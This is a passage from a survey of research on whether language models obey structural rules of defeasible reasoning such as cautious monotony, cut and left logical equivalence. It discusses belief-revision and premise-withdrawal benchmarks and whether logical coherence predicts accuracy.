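After each new fact in the stories about default rules, Sadhu and colleagues also asked the models whether it strengthened the conclusion, weakened it or had no effect. GPT-5-mini recognised that 95.4% of the contrary facts weakened the conclusion, but it gave the right yes-or-no answer after only 20.3% of them. For Llama 3.1 70B, the figures were 85.1% and 14.9%. The researchers call this "know-but-don't-output".

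This pattern need not be incoherent. A model given evidence against a conclusion may reasonably rate the case as weaker and now answer "unknown". It may even keep answering "yes" if the conclusion's probability has fallen from, say, 0.99 to 0.95. In these stories the contrary fact often defeats the conclusion outright, so keeping "yes" would be a mistake. But to show that a model's answers conflict with its own assessment of the evidence, the researchers would need to separate "yes" answers from "unknown" answers.

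They did check whether the order of the two questions mattered, by reversing it for six models. In the original order, the model first said whether the conclusion held and then described the effect of the new fact, so it could have chosen the description to fit its answer. With the order reversed, Gemma 4 31B's recognition of weakening facts fell from 97.0% to 26.4%, and Qwen3-32B's fell from 80.3% to 41.4%. Much of the models' apparent recognition depended on having answered the other question first. GPT-5-mini and Llama 3.1 70B, which had shown the largest mismatches, weren't among the six.

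Reversing the order widened the gap between supporting and contrary facts in most of the models. A mid-sized Gemma 4 model had no gap in the original order but a 26-point gap in the reversed order. Asking a model about the effect of a fact can therefore change whether it keeps its conclusion, which is another reason to put each question in a separate conversation.

The answer key for the redundant condition is open to question. In this condition, a model has already concluded that a zibber doesn't float, and then learns a second reason why it wouldn't. In 84% of such cases, Llama 3.1 70B said that the second reason weakened the claim that the zibber floats. The researchers count that as an error because the verdict was already "no". But someone who already has one reason to doubt a claim could sensibly say that a second reason weakens the case for it further.

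### Unrelated beliefs after a revision

*AGM-Bench*, a 2026 benchmark based on the AGM postulates for belief revision, tested seven models, including o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, on 2,400 artificial scenarios. All seven usually accepted the new information and avoided contradictions, but they systematically violated two other conditions, inclusion and preservation.

*When is an Example a Counterexample?* (2013) sets out the standard theory, in which inclusion limits a reasoner's new beliefs to what follows from her old beliefs together with the new sentence. Vacuity, described earlier, limits what she may lose. When she hears something she already believes, vacuity amounts to cautious monotony without a premise, and inclusion amounts to cut. A model that violates inclusion has therefore drawn a conclusion it shouldn't have, rather than dropped one.

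Preservation is normally another name for vacuity, as in *Revisable Justified Belief* (2015). *AGM-Bench* lists the two separately and describes preservation as the stability of unrelated beliefs, so the word must mean something else there. Preservation in this sense may also apply when the new information contradicts something the model believed. The standard postulates don't specify which beliefs count as unrelated in that case, so the result depends on how the scenarios define "unrelated".

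Tests of inclusion and vacuity also don't cover rational monotony in general, because a model could do well on both and still violate rational monotony when it reasons from a premise that contradicts its initial beliefs. The postulate that corresponds to rational monotony is one of AGM's two supplementary postulates, and the benchmark lists neither under its usual name. *Belief Revision and Rational Inference* proves that anyone who follows all eight AGM postulates obeys the whole rational system, and the proof doesn't use inclusion or vacuity.

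*AGM-Bench* also tests repeated revisions of the same beliefs, which none of the eight rules covers. In these tests, the models kept information they should have retracted and dropped beliefs that the new evidence didn't affect. Models trained to reason did better than ordinary chat models on a single revision, but their performance declined faster as the revisions continued.

### Dropping too easily and holding too long

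A model can abandon a conclusion it should have kept or fail to revise one when the evidence requires it, and a single accuracy score combines these mistakes. *When Should Models Change Their Minds?* (2026) introduces BeliefTrack, a benchmark that counts them separately, as "Failed Stay" and "Failed Update". Models have to discover a rule or find the fault in a circuit as evidence comes in. Each task has finitely many possible answers, so a program can work out after every turn which ones are still consistent with the evidence.

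In *Belief Revision*, Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2024) tested about 30 models of that time. The models that were good at updating often did worse when no update was needed. We would expect this pattern if models differed mainly in how willing they are to change an answer, whatever the reason.

Sadhu and colleagues' results for newer models look different. The next table covers their stories about kinds. The first column of figures gives the share of cases in which a model had said yes, read a negative fact about another branch of the tree, and wrongly switched to "no". The second gives the share of contrary facts after which the model's answer was wrong.

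| Model | Switched to "no" after an irrelevant fact | Wrong after a contrary fact |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, with thinking | 2.7% | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.6% | 28.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 4.1% | 31.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.6% | 37.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6.2% | 46.5% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 9.5% | 58.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.8% | 74.5% |

The models that made fewer mistakes of one kind generally made fewer of the other. On these stories, the better models seem to be better at identifying which facts matter, not just more or less likely to keep a conclusion. We can't conclude from the table that keeping a conclusion too long is the more common mistake. The second column is higher throughout, but it counts wrong answers of "unknown", while the first counts only switches to "no".

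Cautious monotony and rational monotony can reveal only the first failure. A model that never withdraws a conclusion obeys full monotony, and therefore both of the weaker rules, even if it concludes that penguins fly. A story with a stated exception, such as the one about cave daxes, would reveal this second failure, but only if the evaluator already knows what the model should conclude.

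## Do language models keep a conclusion when a premise is withdrawn or reworded?

Cut requires a reasoner to keep its conclusions when a premise it would expect anyway is removed, and left logical equivalence requires the same when a premise is reworded in a logically equivalent form. No study seems to have tested a language model for cut by name, but researchers have withdrawn premises mid-conversation, deleted redundant rules and rewritten rules in equivalent forms.

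### Withdrawing a reason for an answer

Park, Lim and Choi (2026), in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, asked ten open-weight models questions to be answered from a set of facts and rules. In the same conversation, the user then withdrew part of that evidence and repeated the question. The right answer now depends only on the evidence that remains, because withdrawing a statement doesn't assert that it is false.

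In the simplest task, the model must choose the candidate with priority or, if nobody has priority, the one with the highest score. Suppose A scores 7, B scores 9 and C scores 5, and B has priority. The answer is B. The user then withdraws "B has priority", but the answer is still B because B has the highest score. In a second version of each case, B swaps scores with another candidate, so withdrawing B's priority changes the answer to that candidate.

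All ten models got the first question right almost every time. After the withdrawal, they were right in 46.7% of cases when the answer should have stayed the same and in 93.1% when it should have changed.

This gap would arise if a model mistakenly took the withdrawal to disqualify B. It would then choose the better of the other two candidates, which is wrong exactly when B has the highest score. The table gives each model's accuracy after the withdrawal, both when it answered directly and when it first wrote a short reason.

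| Model | Should stay, direct | Should change, direct | Should stay, with reason | Should change, with reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.2% | 98.9% | 60.6% | 99.4% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.4% | 87.5% | 13.4% | 99.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 5.4% | 92.6% | 9.0% | 95.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 17.1% | 100.0% | 97.5% | 100.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 29.2% | 100.0% | 95.0% | 99.3% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 61.7% | 55.8% | 97.5% | 43.2% |
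| Gemma 3 12B | 75.2% | 99.9% | 86.0% | 99.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 89.3% | 99.7% | 93.4% | 99.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 91.1% | 96.8% | 94.3% | 81.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.8% | 100.0% | 98.3% | 100.0% |
| Average | 46.7% | 93.1% | 74.5% | 91.8% |

The ten models were right 46.7% of the time on average, but five were right less than 30% of the time and the other five more than 60%. Writing a reason almost eliminated the error in the two smaller Qwen models but hardly helped Mistral. Gemma 3 4B made the opposite mistake when it wrote a reason, often sticking with the first candidate after the scores no longer supported it.

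The written reasons suggest that some models did disqualify the candidate. In one case, S scores 837, X scores 774 and U scores 701, and the user withdraws S's priority. Gemma 3 27B correctly wrote that the highest score now decides, but chose X for having "the highest score at 774". Qwen3-14B kept S in the comparison and chose it. Park and colleagues picked this unusually hard case because so many models failed it.

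The other three datasets are adapted from existing benchmarks. In bAbI, the model uses reports of people's movements to infer where someone is. In FOLIO and ProofWriter, it classifies a statement as true, false or unknown given some premises.

| Dataset | First answer | Should stay, direct | Should change, direct | Should stay, with reason | Should change, with reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a candidate | 100.0% | 46.7% | 93.1% | 74.5% | 91.8% |
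| bAbI | 76.1% | 64.5% | 56.4% | 79.8% | 80.1% |
| FOLIO | 63.1% | 30.9% | 81.3% | 53.5% | 80.9% |
| ProofWriter | 52.7% | 28.6% | 42.3% | 41.2% | 58.4% |

In FOLIO and ProofWriter, whenever the correct answer changes, it changes to "unknown", so a model that answered "unknown" after every withdrawal would get all of those cases right and all the others wrong. The FOLIO results look a little like this, since the models did better on the changed questions than on the original ones. The accuracy figures for these three datasets also include cases where the model's first answer was wrong, so they don't measure how often a model gave up a correct conclusion. The figures for the candidate task do measure this, because nearly all the first answers were correct.

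Two earlier benchmarks, ReviseQA and DeltaLogic, couldn't have revealed the problem, because a model that drops its conclusion after every withdrawal would do well on both. Park and colleagues point out that ReviseQA removes premises only when doing so changes the answer, and that in DeltaLogic the correct answer after losing a supporting premise is always "unknown".

### Instructions and training

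Park and colleagues tried to correct the mistake with instructions such as "Keep the previous answer if it is still supported". In five of the models, instructions to judge from the remaining evidence raised accuracy by an average of 3.2 points when the answer should stay the same. On the candidate task the gain was 8.6 points, but general advice to answer carefully raised accuracy by 7.0, so most of the gain may not come from mentioning the remaining evidence. On FOLIO, accuracy fell slightly. The researchers also generated the first answers separately for the runs without instructions, so differences this small are hard to interpret.

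Fine-tuning the same five models on 500 to 1,000 examples from one dataset at a time worked much better. On new cases from the same dataset, the models improved by an average of 31.5 to 53.2 points where the answer should stay the same, and all five got at least 98.8% of these cases right on the candidate task.

Little of this carried over to other tasks. After training on the candidate task alone, accuracy on questions whose answer should stay the same rose by an average of 6.0 points on FOLIO, 2.0 on ProofWriter and 5.8 on bAbI. Most of the FOLIO gain came from Gemma 3 4B, which improved by 23.4 points, while Llama 3.1 8B got 10.8 points worse. Gemma also lost 12.4 points on the FOLIO questions whose answer should change to "unknown", so it may simply have become less likely to answer "unknown". A developer could therefore train a model to pass one withdrawal test without making it much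 better at judging what the remaining evidence supports.

### Why this is close to cut but not the same

Cut applies only if the remaining premises would lead the reasoner to expect the withdrawn one. It doesn't apply here, because the scores 7, 9 and 5 give no reason to expect that B has priority. A model that abandons B has still made a mistake, since B's high score is a separate reason for choosing it. But none of the eight rules forbids the change, so we can identify the mistake only by working out the right answer.

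The other datasets aren't designed to meet cut's condition either. The researchers chose withdrawals that leave the answer unchanged but didn't require the withdrawn premise to follow from the others. For bAbI, they might withdraw a report that Mary went to the kitchen when a later report puts her in the garden. Nobody could infer from the later report that she had gone to the kitchen. In their illustration of ProofWriter, Anne is blue and kind, blue people are quiet, and kind people are quiet. If the user withdraws "Anne is blue", she is still quiet because she is kind, but her kindness doesn't imply that she is blue.

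One published ProofWriter case comes closer. Its facts include that a bald eagle is big and that it is blue, and one rule is that if the eagle is big, it is blue. The user withdraws the fact that the eagle is blue, along with two other rules, but that fact still follows from the eagle's size. However, the question is whether the eagle is blue, so the withdrawn premise is also the conclusion. Cut can't fail in such a case, because its condition and its requirement are both that the reasoner infers "blue" from the remaining premises.

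The eagle example would make a better test of left logical equivalence than of Cut. One of the two withdrawn rules duplicates a rule that remains, but the second doesn't follow from the remaining premises. If the user had withdrawn only the fact and the duplicate, the premises before and after would have been logically equivalent. In general, if A logically implies B, then "A and B" is equivalent to A, so left logical equivalence already covers the removal of B. Cut adds something only when A makes B reasonable to expect but doesn't logically imply it.

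All five models whose reasons the paper prints got the eagle question wrong when they wrote a reason. Qwen3-14B, for example, overlooked the rule about size and wrote that nothing remaining made the eagle blue. The mistake is partly excusable, because someone who takes back "the eagle is blue" without explanation may have found out that it isn't, and a listener could reasonably infer this. That excuse doesn't apply to the candidates, because B has the highest score even if B never had priority.

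### An item that would test cut

We can change the candidate task so that it meets cut's condition:

*We choose the candidate with priority or, if nobody has priority, the one with the highest score. The longest-serving candidate has priority in 99% of cases. Ben has served longest. Ana has the highest score. Ben has priority.*

The evaluator needs three separate conversations. In the first, she leaves out the last sentence and asks whether the model expects Ben to have priority. In the second, she includes it and asks whom the model expects us to choose. In the third, she leaves it out again and asks the same question as in the second. If the model answers "yes" in the first and "Ben" in the second, cut requires it to answer "Ben" in the third.

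Ana must have the highest score, because if Ben had it, the model could choose him without inferring that he has priority, and the item would have the same weakness as the original task. As before, the 99% figure rules out a threshold as the explanation. Some of Pfeifer and Kleiter's participants violated the cut rule even when they had exact percentages, so the item is worth giving to people as well.

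In a fourth conversation, the evaluator can include the last sentence and then withdraw it, giving a harmless reason, such as that it came from another department's file. Comparing this answer with the one from the third conversation separates the effect of withdrawing the premise from the effect of not having it. Park and colleagues don't report such a comparison. Without it, a model that obeys cut in separate conversations could appear to violate cut only because it treats every withdrawal as a sign that its answer was wrong.

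They did check whether a model's first answer influenced its second. On the candidate task, they blocked the final position in the prompt from drawing directly on the first answer. Accuracy on cases where the answer should stay the same rose by only 0.9 points on average across the nine models tested this way. On bAbI it fell by 9 points. Information about the first answer could still reach the model through other parts of the prompt, so using separate conversations is still the safer design.

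### The same theory in prose and in symbols

As we saw, some models change their answers when two premises swap places, which violates left logical equivalence. In *DeFAb*, Cooper and Velasquez (2026) changed the presentation much more drastically, from ordinary prose to formal notation. Models taking their benchmark have to supply a missing fact or rule that would explain something, rather than work out what follows from a set of premises.

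For example, a set of rules might describe which animals hibernate. In a Level 2 task, the rule that bears hibernate is missing, and the model has to pick it from a list that includes tempting alternatives, such as the overly broad "mammals hibernate". In a Level 3 task, the rules imply that polar bears hibernate, but polar bears are active in winter, so the model has to write an exception. It gets full marks if the exception corrects the conclusion about polar bears without changing any other expectation, and half marks if the exception also cancels other expectations. A simple logic program solves every task in under 50 microseconds.

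Left logical equivalence applies to such tasks indirectly. If two descriptions of the animals are equivalent, they remain equivalent when we add the same rule to both, so a rule that explains the polar bears under one description also explains them under the other. A model may still choose a different rule for each description without violating the property, provided both rules explain the bears.

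Cooper and Velasquez tested four leading models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi-K2.5. They report a best score of 65%, which falls to 23.5% when they take the worst case over four renderings of the same content. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the 23.5% is for Level 2, while the detailed results list the 65% under Level 3, as DeepSeek-R1's average over two ways of prompting. The introduction gives the 65% as a Level 2 score. The main evaluation has only 35 Level 3 tasks.

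The models scored between 14.6% and 22.0% on the narrative prose version and between 72.8% and 94.1% on the formal versions. But a program had to convert each answer back into a formal rule before scoring it, and it failed on 11,765 answers to the prose version, compared with 4,779 for the most formal one. Much of the drop therefore comes from answers that the program couldn't read. In some of these, a model may have given the right rule in an unexpected form.

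A later version of the paper counts these failures separately. It tests six newer models on 336 tasks about gene functions, each written in two prompt styles with the same logical content.

| Model | Solved, direct style | Solved, structured style | Valid answers that didn't solve the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 336 | 336 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 336 | 336 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 133 | 336 | 0 |
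| Claude Sonnet 5 | 306 | 244 | 11 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 273 | 38 | 25 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 205 | 99 | 0 |

Changing the style greatly improved some models' results and greatly worsened others'. But only 36 of the 1,054 failures were valid answers that failed to solve the task. Another 652 broke the requirements for how to give an answer, and 366 ran into the length limit. None of Claude Sonnet 5.5's 203 failures in the direct style was a valid but wrong answer. Scoring answers only as right or wrong would have made the model's reasoning seem to depend heavily on wording.

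The two GPT models solved every task in both styles, so their answers were stable across the two. The tasks are easier than the polar bear example suggests, though. Cooper and Velasquez found that an answer can pass by making an exception only for the case in question, even if similar cases should share that exception.

### Deleting and rewriting rules

Bao and Fu (2025), in *Less Is More for Multi-Step Logical Reasoning of LLM Generalisation*, rewrote rules using the laws of logic, which guarantees that the versions are equivalent. Their task is deductive. In the puzzles, Anne is green or blue, and a chain of rules without exceptions leads from her colour to her being cold, rough, young and nice. The models answer true or false to four questions about her. Bao and Fu fine-tuned three small models on 80 of these puzzles, then tested them on altered versions of 100 puzzles, including those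 80.

| Change to the puzzle | BERT-base | Qwen2-1.5B | TinyLlama-1.1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete a redundant rule | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete an essential rule | 29.5% | 25% | 25% |
| Add a fact that contradicts the conclusions | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Rewrite by one law (lowest of six) | 99.25% | 95.25% | 100% |
| Rewrite by two to five laws | 100% | 64.5% | 99.25% |

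The models appear to pass both tests. They keep their answers when a redundant rule is removed, and nearly always do when a premise is reworded using a single logical law. Only Qwen2 has trouble when several rewrites are combined. The first version of Bao and Fu's paper, posted six days earlier, reported that all three models kept their answers under the combined rewrites too.

But a model could get nearly the same results by ignoring the rules. The original questions ask about steps in the chain, so their answers are presumably all "true". A model that always says "true" would then score 100% on the original puzzles and after every harmless deletion or rewrite. It would do badly when an essential rule was deleted, and it would score 0% if the contradictory facts turned every correct answer into "false". Bao and Fu call the results for essential rules "near-chance", but guessing between two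 answers gives 50%, not 25%. The models seem to have kept giving their old answers. But Qwen2 had trouble with combined rewrites, so its answers sometimes depended on the text.

So BERT's perfect score on the combined rewrites is weak evidence that it satisfies left logical equivalence. Stronger evidence would require showing that a model correctly answers puzzles whose original answer is "false", both before and after the rewrite.

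An evaluator can't apply all of the same rewrites to defeasible rules. Two of the six laws, contraposition and the one that turns "if" into "or", don't preserve the meaning of a defeasible rule such as "birds normally fly", so a model that treats the original and the rewritten rule differently hasn't made a mistake. An evaluator can still swap the order of two conditions, as when "brown birds that sing" becomes "singing birds that are brown".

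A rewrite that preserves meaning can still be hard to recognise as equivalent. The standard form of left logical equivalence covers every pair of equivalent sentences, including those whose equivalence takes a long proof to establish, so no reasoner with limited time can satisfy it. If a model fails after five combined rewrites, the puzzle may only have become harder, but a failure after swapping two premises is difficult to excuse.

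### How rewording can imitate other violations

A model that fails left logical equivalence may appear to fail any of the other properties. Suppose a model changes its answer from "yes" to "no" in 10% of stories only because the wording changed. An evaluator tests it for cautious monotony by adding a sentence that the model already expected. This also changes the wording, so the model drops its conclusion in about 10% of the relevant cases, whatever the new sentence is about. She would find a similar failure rate for rational monotony if she added an irrelevant fact, and for cut if she removed a sentence.

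She can measure the effect of wording with the control suggested earlier, which repeats a fact already in the story. This changes only the wording, because "A and A" is logically equivalent to A. If the model drops its conclusion in 10% of those stories and in 12% of the stories that add a new but expected fact, she has little evidence that it breaks cautious monotony. If the rates are 1% and 12%, wording explains almost none of the difference.

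The withdrawal results need a matching control. If a model changes its answer when the evaluator withdraws a premise, she can also withdraw something plainly irrelevant, such as a remark about the weather, before concluding that the model breaks cut. If the model changes its answer then too, it is probably reacting to the act of withdrawal, as OLMo 3 seems to have done with the candidates.

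## Do violations predict unreliable reasoning?

An evaluator who finds violations might conclude that the model has made a mistake somewhere, that it is less accurate than models with fewer violations, or that its answers to these particular questions are probably wrong. The first conclusion follows from logic alone, as long as the correct answers obey the property. The other two require experiments, and evidence on one doesn't settle the other, because comparing models doesn't show which of a model's answers to doubt.

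### What logic guarantees

Suppose a model expects Fep to be mippy and torbid, but stops expecting Fep to be torbid after reading the form that says Fep is mippy. If the answer key obeys cautious monotony, it can't contain this combination, so at least one of the three answers is wrong, but we can't tell which. The model may have been wrong to drop "torbid", wrong to expect it in the first place, or wrong to expect Fep to be mippy.

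This puts only a weak limit on accuracy. In the earlier example of 200 stories with 12 violations, the model gave 600 answers, and at least 12 of them were wrong. So it got at most 98% of them right, and possibly far fewer. A model with no violations could still get every answer wrong, for example by always answering yes when the correct answer is always no.

Making the answers consistent can even add errors. Suppose the model's only mistake was to predict that Fep would be mippy, and it correctly dropped "torbid" after reading the form. If a developer trains it to keep "torbid", the violation disappears, but the model gives two wrong answers instead of one.

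A violation doesn't show that anything is wrong if the correct answers themselves break the property. For example, the visitor in the city of 1,000 restaurants broke rational monotony, although each of her judgements fitted the facts.

### Do stronger rules lead to better conclusions?

Schurz and Thorn (2012), in *Reward versus risk in uncertain inference*, used computer simulations to compare reasoners who follow weaker and stronger rules. Their four reasoners use these systems:

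- *System O*, the weak rules that hold at every probability threshold.
- *System P*.
- *System Z*, Pearl's version of rational closure, which obeys rational monotony.
- *Quasi-classical reasoning* (QC), which treats "birds fly" as if it had no exceptions and so obeys full monotony.

Each system allows every inference that the ones above it allow, and more.

Thorn and Schurz (2013), in *A Utility Based Evaluation of Logico-Probabilistic Systems*, repeated the simulations with an additional scoring method. Their program creates a world with four yes-or-no features (say, being a bird, being green, having feathers and flying) and assigns a random probability to each of the 16 combinations. It then gives the reasoners between one and four true rules, such as "95% of birds fly", and the reasoners draw every conclusion they can from a list of 464 candidates. The program ran 1,000 worlds for each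 setting.

Each conclusion comes with a lower limit, such as "at least 95% of green birds fly". Systems P, Z and QC calculate the limit by adding up the exceptions to the rules they use, so a conclusion that needs two 95% rules gets a limit of 90%. System O uses the probability of the weakest rule. The limits from O and P are always correct, because those systems draw only conclusions that the laws of probability guarantee. The limits from Z and QC can be wrong. For example, System Z infers that green birds fly from the rule about birds, although green birds in this particular world might not.

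The researchers scored the conclusions in several ways. One score is a third minus the distance between the limit and the true probability, since two random guesses differ by a third on average. Another rewards a correct limit for being high and penalises a limit that is too high. The score added in 2013 is the expected profit from buying randomly priced bets whenever the price is below the limit.

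Schurz and Thorn concluded in 2012 that System Z offered the best balance between drawing useful conclusions and avoiding bad ones. On average, QC lost points at every setting on the conclusions it drew beyond Z's. QC did better under the betting score, where these extra conclusions often made a small profit. But Thorn and Schurz found that a bettor would have done better by ignoring the rules and giving every conclusion a limit of one half.

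In *Ampliative Inference Under Varied Entropy Levels*, Thorn and Schurz then tested worlds that differ in how evenly probability is spread over the 16 combinations. Entropy measures this evenness and ranges from 0, when one combination is certain, to 4, when all are equally likely. The reasoners got three rules, each with a probability of at least 0.9. The table gives the average number of extra conclusions per world, the share whose limits were too high, and the average distance between the limit and the true probability.

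| Entropy | Z beyond P: number | Too high | Distance | QC beyond Z: number | Too high | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 10.3 | 80% | 0.10 | 3.6 | 98% | 0.47 |
| 3.0 | 23.3 | 69% | 0.14 | 20.8 | 96% | 0.51 |
| 2.0 | 34.7 | 70% | 0.26 | 42.6 | 96% | 0.53 |
| 1.0 | 40.1 | 75% | 0.36 | 51.6 | 95% | 0.54 |
| 0.5 | 40.6 | 77% | 0.40 | 53.8 | 96% | 0.55 |

Most of System Z's extra limits are too high, but they are close to the truth in high-entropy worlds. They also had a positive betting score at every entropy level. QC's extra limits are nearly always much too high.

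These results support refusing full monotony, but they don't show that a reasoner who breaks rational monotony makes more errors. A reasoner who uses only System P breaks rational monotony whenever she expects birds to fly, has no view on their colour and declines to say whether green birds fly. Yet she never states a limit that is too high. A reasoner who uses System Z obeys rational monotony, but about 70% to 80% of the extra limits she states are too high. She makes more mistakes but also states far more limits, and whether that is better depends on how harmful a wrong answer is compared with no answer.

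On average, System P adds only between 0.06 and 2.8 conclusions to System O's in these worlds, so the simulations hardly test whether cautious monotony is useful. They also test System Z, which is only one way of obeying rational monotony.

The random worlds probably understate how well System Z performs in practice, too. The program draws a separate probability of flying for every combination of the other three features, so colour nearly always makes some difference to flying. In the real world, we know of many features that make no difference. A reasoner who assumes that unmentioned features are irrelevant should therefore do better there than in the simulation.

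### Are more coherent models more accurate?

Without direct tests of cautious monotony or cut, we have to rely on studies of related kinds of incoherence, mainly in the probabilities that models give. The closest is *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024), which asked eight models, including GPT-4o and o1-preview, to predict events that took place after their training data ended. It tested some models both with and without step-by-step reasoning.

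For each forecaster, they measured accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared distance between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). For each of ten kinds of consistency, they also asked about logically related events and calculated how much a trader could be sure of winning by betting against the forecasts. The table gives the correlation between inconsistency and forecasting error for some of these kinds, along with the nearest structural rule. MMLU is a general test of knowledge.

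| Measure | Nearest rule | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional forecasts | Cut and cautious monotony | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Conjunctions | And | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Paraphrases | Left logical equivalence | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Negations | None | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| All ten checks | | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Errors on MMLU | | 0.55 | 0.38 |

A forecaster passes the check on conditional forecasts if their probability for B, multiplied by their probability for C given B, equals their probability for B and C together. The limits on cautious monotony and cut come from the same equation, so it is encouraging that this check predicts accuracy best. But a forecaster can fail it without breaking either rule, for example by giving these three probabilities as 0.9, 0.9 and 0.95.

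Stronger models may be both more coherent and more accurate, without either causing the other. Paleka and colleagues accept that this explains part of the correlation. We can use MMLU scores to judge how much. All ten checks together predicted forecasting error only slightly better than MMLU did, while the conditional check did much better on both sets of questions. But with so few forecasters, the best of ten checks will look good partly by luck.

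*Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) reports that larger Claude models tended to be more accurate and more logically coherent, but that Claude 1.2 was an exception and did best on both. This suggests that accuracy and coherence can go together even when size doesn't explain it, but the evidence is only one model.

Other results go against the correlation. In *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) gave seven models some of a patient's measurements and asked whether the patient had diabetes, then revealed the rest and asked again. Each time, they calculated the model's probability of diabetes from how likely it was to give each of two one-letter answers. They also asked how likely the new measurements would be with and without diabetes, and used Bayes' theorem to calculate what the second probability should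 have been.

A weak model can come out best on one measure of coherence. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, was the most coherent. Its answers differed from the calculated ones by about 24 percentage points (root mean square), compared with about 50 for the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Flash. Paleka and colleagues had left Llama 3.1 8B's basic forecaster out of their correlations because it did worse than always answering 50%, and they thought including such poor forecasters would unfairly help their case.

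The best models may also contradict themselves too rarely for a useful comparison between them. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) repeatedly asked models the same questions, chosen so that neither ambiguity nor indifference could excuse a contradiction. Leading models rarely contradicted themselves, but models fine-tuned on a narrow task to study a particular flaw often did, on topics such as AI safety and their own introspection. Coherence tests may therefore be better at detecting models damaged by training than at ranking good ones.

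### Beliefs, bets and diagnoses

A model might act sensibly despite having incoherent beliefs, or ignore its beliefs even when they are coherent. Pal and colleagues asked models for the probability of events from a forecasting site, then showed them the market's price and had them bet. Each model bet on the side its stated probability favoured at most 79% of the time, and the GPT models often did so less than half the time. The bets weren't random, since each model chose the same side 85% to 90% of the time when the researchers changed the goal of the betting.

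Some of these bets may be more reasonable than they look, because the prompt described the market as fair, and a fair market's price gives a forecaster a reason to change her estimate. But the prompt also told the models to bet in line with their beliefs, so this can't excuse a consistent preference for the wrong side.

Pal and colleagues also told models that their answers were wrong and checked whether the models gave up uncertain answers more readily than confident ones. Scores range from −1 to 1, where 1 means that a model was consistently more likely to keep the answers it was more confident in. By one measure of confidence, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.99 on school mathematics and −0.89 on short factual questions. An evaluator who finds a model coherent in one subject therefore can't assume it is coherent in another.

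Results on medical decisions are more favourable. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked four models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, for the probability that a patient had a condition. In a separate conversation, they asked each model to decide whether to diagnose the condition, rule it out or make no diagnosis. If the stated probability reflects all the information the model is using, also knowing its decision shouldn't improve predictions of whether the patient has the condition.

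Adding the decision reduced the prediction error, which means that the models' decisions contained information missing from their stated probabilities. But the reduction was small for the stronger models, averaging about 5% to 6% for the two GPT-5 settings and DeepSeek-R1, compared with 15% for Llama 4 Scout. This agrees with what Smolin and Wilder found about stated probabilities in capable models.

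The two studies of actions are less opposed than they seem. Yamin and colleagues allowed a model any preferences that could explain all its decisions, whereas Pal and colleagues told the models what to maximise and counted every departure from that goal. Yamin and colleagues also tested newer models, so we can't tell how much of the difference in results comes from the method.

Yamin and colleagues also tested whether a model's probabilities are consistent with each other. The probability it gives for illness should equal the average of the probabilities it would give after learning the answer to one more question, weighted by how likely each answer is. The models usually did much worse on this test than a simple statistical predictor, and those that did well on the decision tests didn't necessarily do well on this one. A model's violation rate for cautious monotony would therefore be weak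 evidence about whether its decisions follow its beliefs.

### What incoherence costs, and what training changes

Incoherent probabilities can be costly even if nobody knows which one is wrong. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.9 that Fep is mippy, 0.9 that Fep is torbid, and 0.6 that Fep is torbid if mippy, and will buy or sell bets at those prices. A trader can then make three deals with it:

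- Sell it, for 90 cents, a bet that pays $1 if Fep is torbid.
- Sell it, for 36 cents, a bet that pays 40 cents if Fep is mippy.
- Buy from it, for 60 cents, a bet that pays $1 if Fep is torbid, with the money back if Fep isn't mippy.

The trader makes $1.26 if Fep is neither mippy nor torbid, and 26 cents otherwise. Philosophers call a set of bets like this, which guarantees the other side a loss, a Dutch book.

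*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes using the size of the best Dutch book to evaluate models and as a penalty in training. Bruno de Finetti proved that no Dutch book exists if and only if the probabilities fit some coherent distribution. Checking for Dutch books therefore tests everything that the laws of probability require of the model's answers, without an answer key.

This also separates harmful violations of cautious monotony from harmless ones. No trader can exploit a threshold reasoner whose probability for "torbid" falls only from 0.9 to 0.889. The Dutch book argument is an objection to a reasoner's probabilities rather than to the policy of accepting whatever is probable enough.

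Andrews stresses that coherence doesn't make a model good. A model can be coherent and poorly calibrated, or incoherent and well calibrated, and a perfectly coherent model may have terrible beliefs and goals. He proposes adding the penalty to other training signals.

Attempts to improve accuracy by removing inconsistencies have had mixed results. Paleka and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o-mini's forecasts to fit its forecasts for related questions. The adjusted forecasts were more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment, but neither their consistency on other checks nor their accuracy reliably improved. They point out that a forecaster who always says 50% passes the checks on negation and paraphrase. Park, Lim and Choi's fine-tuning also generalized poorly, since its gains on one withdrawal task hardly carried over to the others.

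Training for accuracy seems to do more for coherence. Andrews reports that Chandak and colleagues (2025) rewarded a model for accurate forecasts and found that it also became more consistent on Paleka and colleagues' benchmark, although they hadn't trained it for that. He also cites Qiu and colleagues (2026), who trained models to imitate a reasoner that follows Bayes' theorem and found improvements on new tasks.

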